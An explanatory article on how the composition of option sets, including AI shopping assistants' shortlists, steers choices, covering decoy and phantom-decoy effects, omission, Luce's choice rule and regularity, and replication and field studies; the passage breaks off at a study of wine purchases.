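# How AI-curated option sets steer choices: decoys, omissions and the illusion of choice

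## What is an option set, and who composes it?

An option set is the collection of alternatives a person can see and choose from at one moment, such as the dishes on a menu, the flights on a results page or the laptops in a chatbot's reply. Psychologists and economists have studied for decades how the make-up of a set affects what people pick from it. AI assistants now compose these sets too, often for one user at a time. For instance, OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a feature that can take a request for a gaming laptop under $1,000, ask a few questions, search the web for some minutes and return a buyer's guide to the top products.

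Suppose a user asks an assistant for a laptop and the assistant shows two. Laptop A costs 600 euros and runs for 8 hours on its battery. Laptop B costs 900 euros and runs for 14. The user cares only about price and battery life, and an extra hour of battery is worth 50 euros to them. Then

value = 50 × hours − price

gives 400 − 600 = −200 for A and 700 − 900 = −200 for B, so the user is indifferent. (The minus sign only reflects that the formula ignores everything else a laptop is good for.) Indifference makes this a useful test case, because if such users lean systematically toward B, the lean has to come from something other than their views on price and batteries.

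The *composer* of an option set is whoever decides what enters it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein coined the broader term *choice architecture* in their 2008 book *Nudge* for the way someone selects, describes and arranges options for a chooser. *Steering* occurs when the design of the set or of the advice changes which option people choose, whether or not anyone intends the change. Measuring it requires comparing choices from one list with choices from another, and no list is an obviously neutral baseline.

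### Changing the list and talking about it

A composer who wanted to sell more of B could alter the set in three ways. The first is to add what researchers call a decoy, a laptop that costs slightly more than B and has a slightly shorter battery life, so that B looks good by comparison. The second is to add a very expensive laptop with an enormous battery, which makes B the middle option. The third is to leave out a better option. A laptop at 700 euros with 12 hours of battery life would be worth −100 to this user, which is better than both A and B, but a user who never sees it probably won't notice the omission.

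Persuasion changes the user's weights while the option set stays fixed. The assistant shows only A and B, and argues that travellers regret a short battery life. If the user comes to value an hour of battery life at 60 euros instead of 50, A is worth −120 and B −60, so they are no longer tied. In the three previous cases, the user's value of 50 euros per hour did not have to change.

Real AI products mix composition with persuasion. According to OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT gives some of the products it lists labels such as "Budget-friendly" or "Most popular", and OpenAI cautions that it does not guarantee these labels. An experiment that varies both the list and its persuasive labels at once cannot show which influenced the buyer. Evidence that a chatbot can persuade people to choose B therefore doesn't show that its list alone would have had that effect. The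 order of the options, a preselected default and the number of options also matter, so a clean test of composition holds all three constant.

### What a consistent chooser would do

To say that a change to the option set influenced people's choices, we need a baseline for what they would have chosen if it had no influence. Two principles provide one. In what follows, P(x from S) is the probability that someone picks option x from the set S.

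*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) is the principle that preference between two options does not depend on which other options are present. In its probabilistic form it concerns odds: for any two sets S and T that both contain x and y,

P(x from S) / P(y from S) = P(x from T) / P(y from T).

Under the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), if users split evenly between laptops A and B when they see only those two, then those who pick A or B must still split evenly when the list includes a third laptop.

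*Regularity* is the principle that adding an option cannot raise the probability of choosing one already there. If every option in S is also in T, then for each x in S,

P(x from S) ≥ P(x from T).

Regularity allows a new option to draw buyers from A and B in any proportion, but not to increase the number who buy B.

The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce gave the best-known model that satisfies both, in his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*. Each option has a positive strength v, and, as Decision Science News puts the rule in an account of Luce's career, the probability of selecting an option is its strength divided by the sum of the strengths:

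P(x from S) = v(x) / sum of v(y) over all y in S.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, write the strength as e raised to a power α(x), so even a negative value such as −200 gives a positive strength. If laptops A and B have equal value, they get equal strengths, say 2 each, and the rule gives each a share of 2/4, or 50%. Adding a laptop C of strength 1 changes the shares to 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. The odds of A against B stay at 2 to 2 because the denominator cancels, so IIA holds. Regularity holds because a new option can only make the denominator larger.

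Luce's rule, oddly, gives every option some chance of selection, however bad it is. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues remove this feature and prove that a chooser satisfies Luce's underlying axiom exactly when the choice proceeds as if in two stages. The chooser first keeps only the best options in the set, then breaks ties among them by Luce's rule. The user in the example has such a tie between laptops A and B. The strengths used to break it may reflect habits or associations unrelated to the laptops' merits, so even this orderly chooser might favour B for no good reason. But a laptop's strength doesn't depend on what else is on the list. If a worse laptop is added, the chooser never picks it, and the odds between A and B don't change.

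Decoys and extremes can therefore steer only people who depart from this model, but omission can also steer people who fit it. If the laptop worth −100 is left off the list, a perfectly consistent chooser, who would have bought it, settles for A or B.

The literature can be confusing on how regularity and IIA relate. If IIA means Luce's condition on odds, regularity is the weaker requirement, because Luce's rule implies regularity but many choice patterns that satisfy regularity break his rule. In *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) describe IIA and regularity as logically unconnected. They use a different version of IIA, which is equivalent to a condition on how preferences between pairs of options chain together and does not imply regularity.

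Not every breach of IIA is a mistake. Suppose C is the same laptop as A in another colour. Luce's rule gives each of the three laptops a third of the buyers, so B falls from 50% to 33%. A more sensible forecast is that B keeps its half while the two versions of A share the rest, which breaks IIA. Experiments find shifts in this direction. *A unifying Bayesian account of contextual effects in value-based choice* describes this with two equally attractive cars, where adding a third that resembles the second raises preference for the first. Failures of regularity are harder to justify. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) gives an example in which people choose between money and a nice pen, and more of them choose the nice pen when a worse pen is added.

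### Relative and absolute choice share

The two principles need two ways of counting. Call the option that a change to the set is meant to favour the *target*, and the option it is meant to beat the *competitor*. The target's *relative choice share* compares it with the competitor alone:

target / (target + competitor).

Its *absolute choice share* takes in every choice made:

target / (target + competitor + added option).

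IIA fails when adding an option changes the target's share relative to the competitor's, and regularity fails when adding an option raises the target's absolute share. The table gives invented counts for 100 indifferent users, with B as the target and A as the competitor.

| Set and outcome | A | B | C | B's relative share | B's absolute share | IIA | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
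| A and B only | 50 | 50 | – | 50% | 50% | – | – |
| C added, Luce's rule | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 40% | holds | holds |
| C added, near copy of A | 25 | 50 | 25 | 67% | 50% | fails | holds |
| C added, B gains outright | 36 | 60 | 4 | 62.5% | 60% | fails | fails |

In the third row, B's relative share rises by 17 points, but its seller sells no additional laptops. The absolute share is therefore the better measure of whether a list makes money for its composer.

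The comparison in the table is a flawed test because the first set has two options and the others have three. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020), a paper about how travellers pick routes, shows why this difference matters. In a model where people dislike large choice sets, that dislike alone can make regularity fail. Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022), in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, prefer a design with two sets of three options, both containing A and B. The third option favours A in the first set and B in the second, and the researcher averages the share of the favoured option, called the target, over the two sets.

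Regularity can still be tested without the two-option set, by checking whether the target's average absolute share exceeds 50%. If regularity holds, A's share in the first set cannot exceed its share against B alone, and B's share in the second set cannot exceed its share against A alone. Those two-option shares add up to 100%, so the target's average absolute share across the two sets cannot exceed 50%.

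The way results are averaged across sets can create a false effect. Katsimpokis and colleagues give the example of a participant who picks the target 30 times and the competitor 20 times in one set, then the target 10 times and the competitor 15 times in the other. The target's relative shares are 60% and 40%, which average to 50%, meaning no effect. Pooling the raw counts instead gives 40 out of 75, or 53%, a small effect that comes entirely from the unequal totals. Several published studies had pooled their counts this way. The choice between relative and absolute share can also change the conclusion. In one experiment they reanalysed, where people judged which of three rectangles had the largest area, the relative share supported an effect of the inferior option, but the absolute share did not.

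### Who composes an assistant's list

A restaurant menu has an identifiable author. An assistant's shortlist usually has several, and ChatGPT's shopping results show most of them at work.

A model's training is the first influence on the option set. OpenAI says that one input to product selection is the answers the model generates before it considers any search results, so the training data alone can give a laptop an advantage. The shopping research feature runs on a version of GPT-5 mini that OpenAI trained specifically on shopping tasks using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs. OpenAI evaluates the feature's accuracy as the percentage of products in a response that meet the user's stated requirements. This is a sensible way to assess the listed products, but it doesn't account for omissions. A response with three qualifying laptops scores 100% even if it leaves out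 a better one.

The company that deploys the model adds its own rules. In ChatGPT these are OpenAI's safety standards and product policies; a retailer that builds a shop assistant on someone else's model can instruct it to recommend only goods in stock. The system also retrieves pages and data, such as prices and descriptions from outside providers, and sellers supply some of this material. Merchants can apply to send OpenAI a product feed directly, and ChatGPT already draws on the catalogue of Shopify, a platform that hosts online shops. But OpenAI's *Merchant feed terms of service* let the company withhold any merchant's content at its sole discretion. OpenAI also states that product results are not advertisements, which addresses whether sellers pay for a place but not which sellers' goods reach the system.

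The user also helps compose the option set. Mentioning a budget of $30 makes price count for more, and ChatGPT may also draw on its memory of past conversations. But the assistant shapes part of the user's input by deciding what to ask. Martino Banchio, an economist at Bocconi University, describes a user who wants a restaurant and is asked whether they prefer meat or fish, whether the place should be elegant or informal, and what their budget is. These are reasonable questions, but each answer rules out restaurants before the user has seen any.

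These roles can shift without any visible change in the reply. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, reported that OpenAI previously accepted no direct feeds and that outside data providers largely determined the order of merchants for a given product. OpenAI's help page now describes a ranking by availability, price, quality and whether the merchant makes the item or is its primary seller.

With so many parties involved, an option set can steer choices without anyone intending it to. In an example from OpenAI, a user who once said they disliked clowns searches for dog costumes, and ChatGPT leaves out the clown costumes, although the user would have been happy with one. A less anecdotal case is *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), which reports that people's choices become less distinctive and less diverse when they use AI agents to make them. The prompts gave the model 150 items and asked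 what to recommend next. One version added a summary of the person and an instruction to think about that person's preferences, but neither version asked for popular or typical items. The agent in that study made the choice itself, but a similar tendency could presumably determine which laptops reach a shortlist.

Updates to a model can have the same effect. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) examined real conversations and found that steering, which in this paper means suggestions the system initiates, became more frequent and more accepted with newer models. The paper warns that such shifts can come from backend updates that users may not notice. But where ChatGPT acted as an assistant, users went along with its suggestions in 34.4% of conversations and against them in 30.1%.

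That mixed record fits Banchio's observation that the final decision stays with the user, who evaluates the options and can reject them all. He also holds that the most important choice comes earlier, in selecting which questions to ask. Both descriptions are accurate for the buyer looking at A and B. The dispute is over which matters more, and so whether a list returns the decision to the user or hides an earlier step where someone else made it.

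## How can an inferior option change the choice between two others?

The user from the earlier example is torn between laptop A, which costs 600 euros and has 8 hours of battery life, and laptop B, which costs 900 euros and has 14 hours. The assistant then adds laptop D, which costs 950 euros and has 13 hours. B is cheaper than D and runs longer, so anyone who cares only about price and battery life should rule D out. A is also cheaper than D, but its battery runs out five hours sooner.

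An option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. B dominates D but A doesn't, which makes D a decoy for B. If B's share of choices rises when D appears, researchers call the rise an *attraction effect*.

A composer who wanted to sell more of A would place the decoy near A instead, say at 650 euros and 7 hours. A beats that laptop on both price and battery life, while B beats it only on battery life. The user's formula gives both decoys a value of −300, against −200 for A and B, so a consistent chooser would ignore either decoy. *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood, 2013) identifies an attraction effect when people choose each option more often with the decoy that favours it than with the one that favours its rival.

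### The 1982 experiment

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) first documented the effect in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets. Every option had just two attributes. In one of the beer problems, the target cost $1.80 a six-pack and was rated 50 out of 100 for quality, while the competitor cost $2.60 and was rated 70.

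The researchers tried four positions for the decoy. The table shows the beer versions, with laptops that would favour B in the same way.

| Position of the decoy | Beer decoy | Laptop equivalent | Average gain for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range: worse where the target is already weak | $1.80, quality 40 | 950 euros, 14 hours | 13 points, both range positions together |
| Extreme range: much worse there | $1.80, quality 30 | 1,200 euros, 14 hours | see above |
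| Frequency: between the two options where the target is strong | $2.20, quality 50 | 900 euros, 11 hours | 4 points |
| Range-frequency: both at once | $2.20, quality 40 | 950 euros, 13 hours (laptop D) | 8 points |

Across all products and positions, the target's share rose by 9.2 points on average, and it rose in 18 of 24 cases. The comparisons are between different groups of students, most with fewer than 40 members, so the result for any single product is noisy.

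The researchers also asked 93 of the students to choose again two weeks later, with the decoys gone. The effect was much smaller in this comparison. The target got 56% of the choices with the decoy and 53% without it. Huber and colleagues suspect that many students repeated their earlier answers, which would hide part of the effect. That is plausible, but on this evidence the effect could be anywhere between 3 and 9 points.

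### Why this breaks regularity

In the experiment, adding the decoy D made people more likely to choose B, the option D most resembles. By 1982 nobody found a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) shocking, but this one contradicted the usual expectation that a new product takes most of its buyers from the products it resembles, and so would hurt B.

Regularity is harder to break, and a decoy can break it only because it is so unattractive. Only about 2% of choices went to the decoy, so the target's share of all choices was nearly the same as its share of the choices between target and competitor. Each product in a pair was the target for some students and the competitor for others, so the target's average share without a decoy was 50%. With a decoy, it was about 59% of the choices between target and competitor, or roughly 58% of all choices if 2% went to the decoy.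 Under regularity, adding a decoy cannot raise the target's share of all choices above 50%.

If nobody picks the decoy, any shift between the other two options breaks regularity, since one of them must have gained. Huber and colleagues concede that such a breach would be uninteresting by itself, but their result matters more because they predicted which option would gain. Trueblood's comparison is a more lenient test than regularity. A laptop that got 45% with its own decoy and 40% with its rival's would pass, even if neither figure exceeded its share without a decoy.

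People had thought of exceptions to regularity before. In one, a woman in a small town is choosing between two hats and doesn't want one that somebody else could also buy, so if there is a second copy of one hat, she chooses the other. This exception depends on her wanting a unique hat, which is a preference about the set itself, but the beer drinkers' choices violated regularity without requiring any such preference.

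### The Economist subscription

In the best-known illustration, from *Predictably Irrational* (2008), Dan Ariely showed students a subscription offer from *The Economist* with three options: web access for $59, the print edition for $125, and print and web together for $125. The print-only offer is the decoy, since the combination costs the same and includes more. With all three options, 16% chose web access, nobody chose print alone and 84% chose the combination. Without the print-only offer, 68% chose web access and 32% chose the combination.

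A jump of 52 points is more than five times the average in the 1982 experiment, but it proves little on its own. The students weren't spending their own money, and the exercise used only one decoy, with no matching decoy to favour web access. The print-only offer may also have told students who didn't know the magazine's price that the publisher charges $125 for a year of print and adds the web edition free. Choosing the combination for that reason is a sensible inference about the product. The beer problem left less room for such inferences, because students saw a price and a quality rating for every brand and were told to decide on those alone.

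### Four explanations

One explanation is that people judge a difference against the range of values on offer. Without D, prices run from 600 to 900 euros, so the 300-euro gap between A and B fills the whole range. D widens the range to 350 euros, and the gap then fills 86% of it. B's extra cost may therefore seem smaller, while its battery advantage still fills the whole range from 8 to 14 hours. If this is right, a more expensive decoy should work better. With a decoy at 1,200 euros, the gap would fill only half the range. But Huber and colleagues found no extra gain from their extreme range decoys, so stretching the range can't be the full explanation.

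A wider range could even backfire. *Differences attract* (Andersson, Ingebretsen Carlson and Wengström, 2016) tested the idea that people give more weight to attributes on which the options differ more. By that logic, D draws attention to price, which helps A. Participants made more inconsistent choices when a new option increased the largest difference on an attribute, and this focusing effect outweighed decoy effects when the study tested the two against each other.

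Frequency decoys are supposed to work through rank. The psychologist Allen Parducci had found that people rate two items as further apart when others lie between them. D's 13 hours fall between A's 8 and B's 14, so B moves from one place ahead of A on battery life to two, while A stays one place ahead of B on price. If rank matters separately from range, a laptop at 900 euros and 11 hours should help B even though it leaves the price range unchanged. In 1982 such decoys gained only 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

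Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, express the rank idea mathematically. They compare two rules for a chooser who gives each attribute limited attention. The first rule credits an option only for ranking first on an attribute. Adding D changes nothing under this rule, because A is still the cheapest and B still lasts longest. They prove that this rule always obeys regularity as long as the relevant attributes stay the same. The second rule counts every place in the ranking. It can produce the attraction effect, because D pushes A from second to third on battery life but leaves B second on price.

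D may also give the user a reason to choose B. Choosing between A and B requires deciding how much an hour of battery life is worth, but B is better than D regardless, and that is easy to defend to oneself or to a colleague. Ariely and Wallsten (1995), in *Seeking subjective dominance in multidimensional space*, argue that people actively look for dominance to simplify a decision. If so, the effect should vanish when people don't notice the dominance and grow when they have to justify their choice. It should not grow as the decoy gets worse, because B dominates D whether D costs 950 euros or 1,200, and this fits the extreme range result. But the target dominates frequency decoys just as clearly as range decoys, and frequency decoys had much less effect, so dominance alone doesn't explain the results either.

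The last explanation concerns which options people compare. Similar options are easy to compare, so the user may look back and forth between B and D, and B wins every time. Even a user who compared all the pairs and counted wins would end up favouring B:

- A against B: one attribute each
- B against D: two for B
- A against D: one attribute each

A and B had one win each before D was added. Now B has three, A has two and D has one. *Impact of Presentation Order on Attraction Effect* cites eye-tracking studies and decades of work on models of this kind as support.

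If a decoy's effect builds up over many comparisons, time pressure should weaken it, but if the effect comes from a quick mental shortcut, time pressure should strengthen it. Pettibone (2012) tried four levels of time pressure in *Testing the effect of time pressure on asymmetric dominance and compromise decoys*, and the results generally supported the first prediction. *Comparison-induced decoy effects* also supports a role for comparisons. It reports a decoy effect with only one attribute. Parducci's range and frequency principles could not explain this effect, but a theory in which comparisons distort how people perceive the values could explain it.

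A fifth explanation, which has less support, is that D makes people care more about battery life. A decoy would then work like persuasion, by changing the user's weights. Xu (2008) reports in *An examination of the effect of asymmetrically dominated decoys on consumer choice* that the psychologists Douglas Wedell and Jonathan Pettibone found no support for this in a series of studies, but did find support for a shift in how attractive the attribute values seem. In the introduction to a later laboratory experiment, Castillo still judged that nobody had separated a change in weights from a change in the process of choosing. Several of these mechanisms probably operate together, in proportions that vary by product.

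### Options that are unavailable, or worse than everything

A *phantom decoy* is an option that people can see but can't have. Hedgcock, Rao and Chen give the example of a hotel room that is no longer available. Unlike D, a phantom is usually better than the target. Suppose the assistant lists laptop P, at 850 euros and 15 hours, and marks it as sold out. P dominates B but not A, yet listing it tends to make people more likely to choose B.

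The effect can be large. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Pratkanis and Farquhar in which people split about evenly between two paperclips of comparable quality. Others first saw a superior third paperclip, similar to one of the two, and then learned it was unavailable. About four fifths of them chose the paperclip that resembled the unavailable one.

Most explanations of ordinary decoys predict the wrong result here. They imply that P should hurt B, because P stretches the battery range from 6 hours to 7, which makes B's advantage look smaller, and because B loses every comparison with P. A better account combines a reference point with loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. After seeing P, the user measures the other laptops against it. If an hour of battery life is worth 50 euros, A saves 250 euros but gives up 7 hours, worth 350,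 for a net loss of 100. B costs 50 euros more than P and gives up one hour, also a net loss of 100. If losses count double, A comes to 250 − 700 = −450 and B to −200, so the user prefers B.

In *Testing alternative explanations of phantom decoy effects*, Pettibone and Wedell (2007) placed phantom decoys at five positions and found that they increased choices of the target at all but one. The results best matched the predictions of a model based on loss aversion. However, *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* describes a study in which phantoms reduced choices of the target. Participants saw three gambles for 8 seconds, then one became unavailable and they had 2 seconds to choose between the other two. It is unclear whether the difference comes from the gambles or the time pressure.

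A *symmetrically dominated* option is worse than both of the others, such as a laptop at 950 euros and 7 hours. It should favour neither A nor B, because both beat it on price and battery life, and it shrinks the price gap between them to 300/350 of the range and the battery gap to 6/7, which is the same fraction. This makes it a useful control. If B gained as much from this laptop as from D, something other than the decoy's position, such as the longer list, would have to explain the gain.

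### Placing a decoy well

A composer has to know which attributes the user cares about before placing D. If D were also much lighter than B, B would no longer dominate it for users who travel a lot, and some of them would reasonably buy D.

The composer must also know how the user trades one attribute against another, because a decoy can only change the choice of someone who is close to indifferent. In Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016), participants still preferred the target until it cost 8% more than the competitor. On a 900-euro laptop that is 72 euros. A user who values an hour at 40 euros rather than 50 thinks A is the better buy by 60 euros, so D might still move them to B. At 35 euros an hour, A leads by 90 euros and D probably fails. These sums are only a rough guide, since the 8% comes from one experiment with other goods. Researchers who test decoys on animals face the same problem. *A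 phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment* describes how its experimenters ran preference trials with wallabies to find two foods the animals liked equally before introducing a decoy.

The decoy's effect also depends on how far D is from B. If D is too close, the two look like the same laptop, and if it is too far away, people dismiss it. In *Repulsion Effect*, Banerjee (2020) found a case in which a very bad decoy helped the competitor. Both products were excellent on one attribute and mediocre on the other, for example 10 and 4 out of 10 for the target and 9 and 5 for the competitor. Adding a decoy that scored 10 and 1 raised the competitor's share from 69.9% to 79.3%. Banerjee argues that the decoy's terrible score makes people see the target and the competitor as a pair and then pick the one that scores better on the weak attribute. The study had only 120 participants,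 so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

A user who spots the decoy may also become suspicious of whoever put it there. In *Social inferences from choice context*, Bogard, Reiff and colleagues showed people binoculars from an invented Amazon seller. When participants had to name a favourite, with no option to leave, like the students in 1982, a decoy raised the target's share from 72% to 84%. But it also made people distrust the seller more, and raised the share who would rather look at other sellers from 74.5% to 83%. If those who stayed had the same tastes as everyone else, the decoy would reduce the seller's sales of the target from about 18 per 100 shoppers to about 14.

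Kaptein, Van Emden and Iannuzzi (2016), in *Tracking the decoy*, showed that someone assembling a set of options can find a good position for a decoy without a theory of why decoys work. They recruited 7,125 people online and gave them five hypothetical choices: laptops, hotel rooms, *Economist* subscriptions, beer and orange juice. Some people saw no decoy, and some saw one at a random position along one attribute. For the remaining 5,152, an algorithm moved the decoy as the answers came in.

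The algorithm borrows a technique from physics. Applied to laptop D, it would show successive buyers a price that swings slightly around a central value x₀, so that the price at time t is

x(t) = x₀ + a cos(ωt),

where a is the size of the swing and ω its speed. If f(x) is the probability that a buyer picks B when D costs x, then for small swings

f(x(t)) ≈ f(x₀) + a cos(ωt) f′(x₀).

Multiplying each buyer's response by cos(ωt) and averaging over whole cycles leaves (a/2) f′(x₀), which is proportional to the slope of f, while random variation between buyers tends to cancel out. A positive slope means that a more expensive D would sell more of B, so the algorithm raises x₀ a little and repeats. *StreamingBandit; Experimenting with Bandit Policies* (2016), which describes the software behind the experiment, reports a simulation with a true optimum of 5, in which the same method started at 3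 and reached 4.99 after 1,000 observations.

In the real experiment, the algorithm moved decoys toward positions where they worked better. Kaptein and colleagues found that earlier researchers had placed the decoys for the laptops, the hotel rooms and the subscription where they had little effect. They think this explains why attempts to replicate those studies gave inconsistent results. The laptop result fits the 1982 findings well. The original decoy had the same memory as the target and a somewhat shorter battery life, which makes it a frequency decoy, the weakest kind. Giving it less memory as well produced a clear effect.

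These results are better evidence about relative share than about sales. Kaptein and colleagues left out everyone who chose the decoy, so a decoy that took many buyers from the target could still look successful. Two of their decoys, a hotel room and a brand of orange juice, were also slightly cheaper than the target, so the target didn't strictly dominate them. The search needed thousands of answers to find a decoy position that worked on average, and that position may be wrong for any one user. The team also tried three scenarios that nobody had replicated before, and in two of them moving the decoy made no difference.

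## How well do decoys work outside simple experiments?

The 1982 experiment described each beer only by its price and a quality score. People rarely see products described that way. Someone buying a television in a shop reads the price but judges the picture by looking at it, and someone ordering a drink may remember how it tastes. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) tested whether decoys still work when people judge products in these ways and found that they mostly don't.

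### Numbers, pictures and tastes

Nineteen of their 38 studies used realistic products, including drinks, fruit, films and hotel rooms, and none of the nineteen showed an attraction effect. One group chose between two products, and another chose among the same two plus a worse version of one. In one study, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, a soft drink made from powder, and some also tasted grape Kool-Aid at half strength. The weak drink should have made normal grape more appealing, but normal grape's share fell from 53% to 39%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

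Frederick and colleagues tested whether numbers made the difference by offering the same gambles in two formats. Participants could take a 73% chance of $197 or a 28% chance of $516, and some also saw a decoy, a 23% chance of $507. When the probabilities were written as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $516 gamble from 14% to 28%. When they were shown as shaded parts of a wheel, about a quarter chose that gamble with or without the decoy. In a second experiment with smaller prizes, the share rose from 21% to 37% with numbers and was about 35% either way with the wheel. In both experiments, the decoy raised the risky gamble's share only to roughly what it was with the wheel. The wheel may therefore have changed how good the gamble looked, as well as stopping the decoy from working.

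The result was similar for televisions. The target cost $350 and had a picture rating of 5.5 out of 10, the competitor cost $503 and was rated 8.0, and the decoy cost $339 and was rated 3.5. The target almost dominated the decoy, which was only $11 cheaper. Adding the decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57%. With photographs instead of ratings, adding the decoy lowered it from 53% to 35%. When the team repeated the study with about 4,000 web users, the decoy again raised the target's share with ratings but did not lower it with photographs.

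| How people learned about the options | Tests | Significant attraction effects |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5 | 4 |
| Numbers for every attribute, plus a picture or description | 5 | 2 |
| At least one attribute without a number, such as a taste or a photograph | 27 | 0 |

Frederick and colleagues suggest that the comparisons behind the decoy effect need numbers. A buyer can calculate that an extra mile per gallon costs $1,000 with one car and $7,000 with another, but can't make that kind of calculation from a photograph. Similarly, an expensive laptop might make the price gap between two others seem smaller, but weak grape Kool-Aid doesn't make grape seem any closer to cherry.

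The decoy effect in the *Economist* subscription example also failed to replicate. In a version from 2004, 43% of MBA students chose the combined subscription without the print-only offer and 72% chose it with the offer. When Frederick and colleagues gave picnickers the same choice, 26% chose the combined subscription without the print-only offer and 23% chose it with the offer.

Yang and Lynn published a second set of failed replications, *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, in the same journal that year. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (Devine, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) cites both papers as finding decoy effects only in stylised laboratory settings with numerical attributes.

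### The reply, and a test with films

Huber, Payne and Puto answered their critics in *Let's Be Honest about the Attraction Effect* (2014). According to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025), they argued that a decoy may fail for any of these reasons:

- people already strongly prefer one of the two main options
- they have trouble seeing that the target dominates the decoy
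- they differ in how they weigh the attributes
- they strongly like or dislike the decoy itself

Some of the failures fit this list. Someone who hates grape won't switch from cherry because of a weaker grape drink. In the second gamble experiment, the target and the decoy offered the same 28% chance of winning, which is obvious when the chances are written as numbers but hard to see when they are drawn as shaded wheels. But shoppers often have firm tastes and often can't tell at a glance that one product beats another. The reply therefore supports the claim that the effect is real, but also implies that it matters a good deal less in practice.

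Trendl and colleagues (2021) tested the reply directly, using films and making sure that all of the 2014 conditions held. They found an effect of almost exactly zero and concluded that the attraction effect may be limited to stylised experimental materials. This is stronger evidence against the effect than the Kool-Aid result, because a failure to meet the conditions can't explain it.

*The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* proposes one more condition, that a decoy works only if people choosing between it and the competitor don't clearly prefer the competitor. Laptop D is a proper decoy for B when judged one attribute at a time. But the user from the earlier example, who adds everything up, values D less than either A or B, so on this view D gives B no special advantage.

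The paper supports this with star-shaped figures, designed so that the target beat the decoy much more reliably than the competitor did. These figures produced an attraction effect. Rectangles in the same triangular layout had a weaker asymmetry and produced no overall effect. This is good evidence about shapes, but it doesn't show that the films lacked the asymmetry. If the new condition is correct, a composer must also meet it for a decoy to work.

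### When a decoy hurts the target

In a *repulsion effect*, the reverse of the attraction effect, adding a decoy lowers the share of people who choose the option it resembles. Frederick and colleagues cite a thought experiment by the economist David Kreps, in which thinking about mediocre French food makes excellent French food less appealing. They suspect that repulsion may be more common than attraction outside abstract experiments, though only one of their 27 tests that didn't describe the options entirely in numbers found a significant repulsion effect.

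Spektor, Kellen and Klauer (2022), in *The repulsion effect in preferential choice and its relation to perceptual choice*, found repulsion in a more controlled setting. They had 55 people choose from sets of three lotteries, each with two equally likely prizes of up to 2 euros, represented by partly filled bars. In another session, the same people saw the same bars and had to pick the pair that was fullest overall. The decoy lowered the target's relative share in both tasks.

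Eye tracking showed that participants mostly looked over one whole option before moving to the next, and that repulsion was weaker the more they compared the options attribute by attribute. This may help explain the repulsion, and it fits the idea from the previous section that attraction comes from easy comparisons between similar options. But the study didn't control where people looked, so the eye movements might reflect some other difference in how people approached the task.

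### Why the overall evidence depends on the measure

*Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, covers the attraction effect, the compromise effect (an option gains by becoming the middle one) and the similarity effect (a new option takes choices from the one it resembles). All three were robust when measured by relative choice share, but the attraction and compromise effects were weak when measured by absolute choice share.

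Absolute and relative share can disagree because relative share leaves out everyone who chose the decoy. In Frederick and colleagues' web survey about *The Economist*, 25% of people chose the combined subscription without the print-only decoy, and 21% chose it with the decoy. But 18% of the people who saw the decoy chose it. Among the rest, about 26% chose the combined subscription, so its relative share barely changed while its absolute share fell by four points.

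The two measures nearly agreed in 1982, when hardly anyone chose the decoy, but a less obviously bad decoy attracts more buyers, some of whom would otherwise have bought the target. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that decoys shift preferences between two options, but much weaker evidence that they sell more of the target. According to the meta-analysis, nearly all studies also used one specific arrangement of attributes, so pooling them can't show how decoys perform in other arrangements.

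### Flights

Decoys might work better in online shops than in physical ones, because online buyers see much of the information as numbers. In *No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options*, Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues (2022) tested decoys on a working flight-comparison website. A panel above the search results highlighted the cheapest flight and the fastest, and a randomly chosen group of users also saw a decoy there. For example, if the cheapest flight cost $500 and took 14 hours, and the fastest cost $900 and took 6 hours, a flight that cost $950 and took 8 hours would be a decoy for the fastest.

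The main analysis covered 146,851 searches by about 44,000 users. In both versions of the site, about 17% of users selected at least one flight, and about 5% selected one of the two main recommendations. Where the site could have shown a decoy for either flight, users selected the target and the competitor at almost the same rate, about 2% each.

With rates this low, the experiment could have missed a small effect. A rough calculation from the published rates and test statistic puts the target's relative share between about 45% and 55%. That range is hard to reconcile with the average gain of 9 points reported in 1982, but it is consistent with a gain of one or two points.

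The manipulation was also mild. The full results list, which averaged about 38 flights, already contained the decoy for everyone, so the experiment changed only whether the panel highlighted it. The researchers also had to pick decoys from real flights, which differed in airline and departure time. When people searched more than 28 days before departure, they selected the target more often than the competitor (2.26% against 1.72%). But the researchers ran so many subgroup tests that they put little weight on the significant results.

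Rafai and colleagues think decoys may suit a producer or reseller, who can set prices, better than a search engine that can only rearrange what others sell. They describe just one earlier field experiment with real purchases, in which researchers placed dominated baked beans in a local grocery shop. Some of the decoys were low-quality beans in damaged cans, which an airline website has no way of imitating. (They also mention a set of field experiments on hand hygiene in a food factory, but the journal retracted that paper over anomalies in the data.)

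### Wine, and the limits of purchase records

Devine and colleagues looked for decoy effects in 3.6 million wine purchases at a British grocery chain between August and October 2019. They knew what each loyalty-card customer had bought but not what was on the shelf, so they assumed that wines bought in the same shop on the same day had been available together. They measured quality by average ratings on Vivino, a wine-review app.

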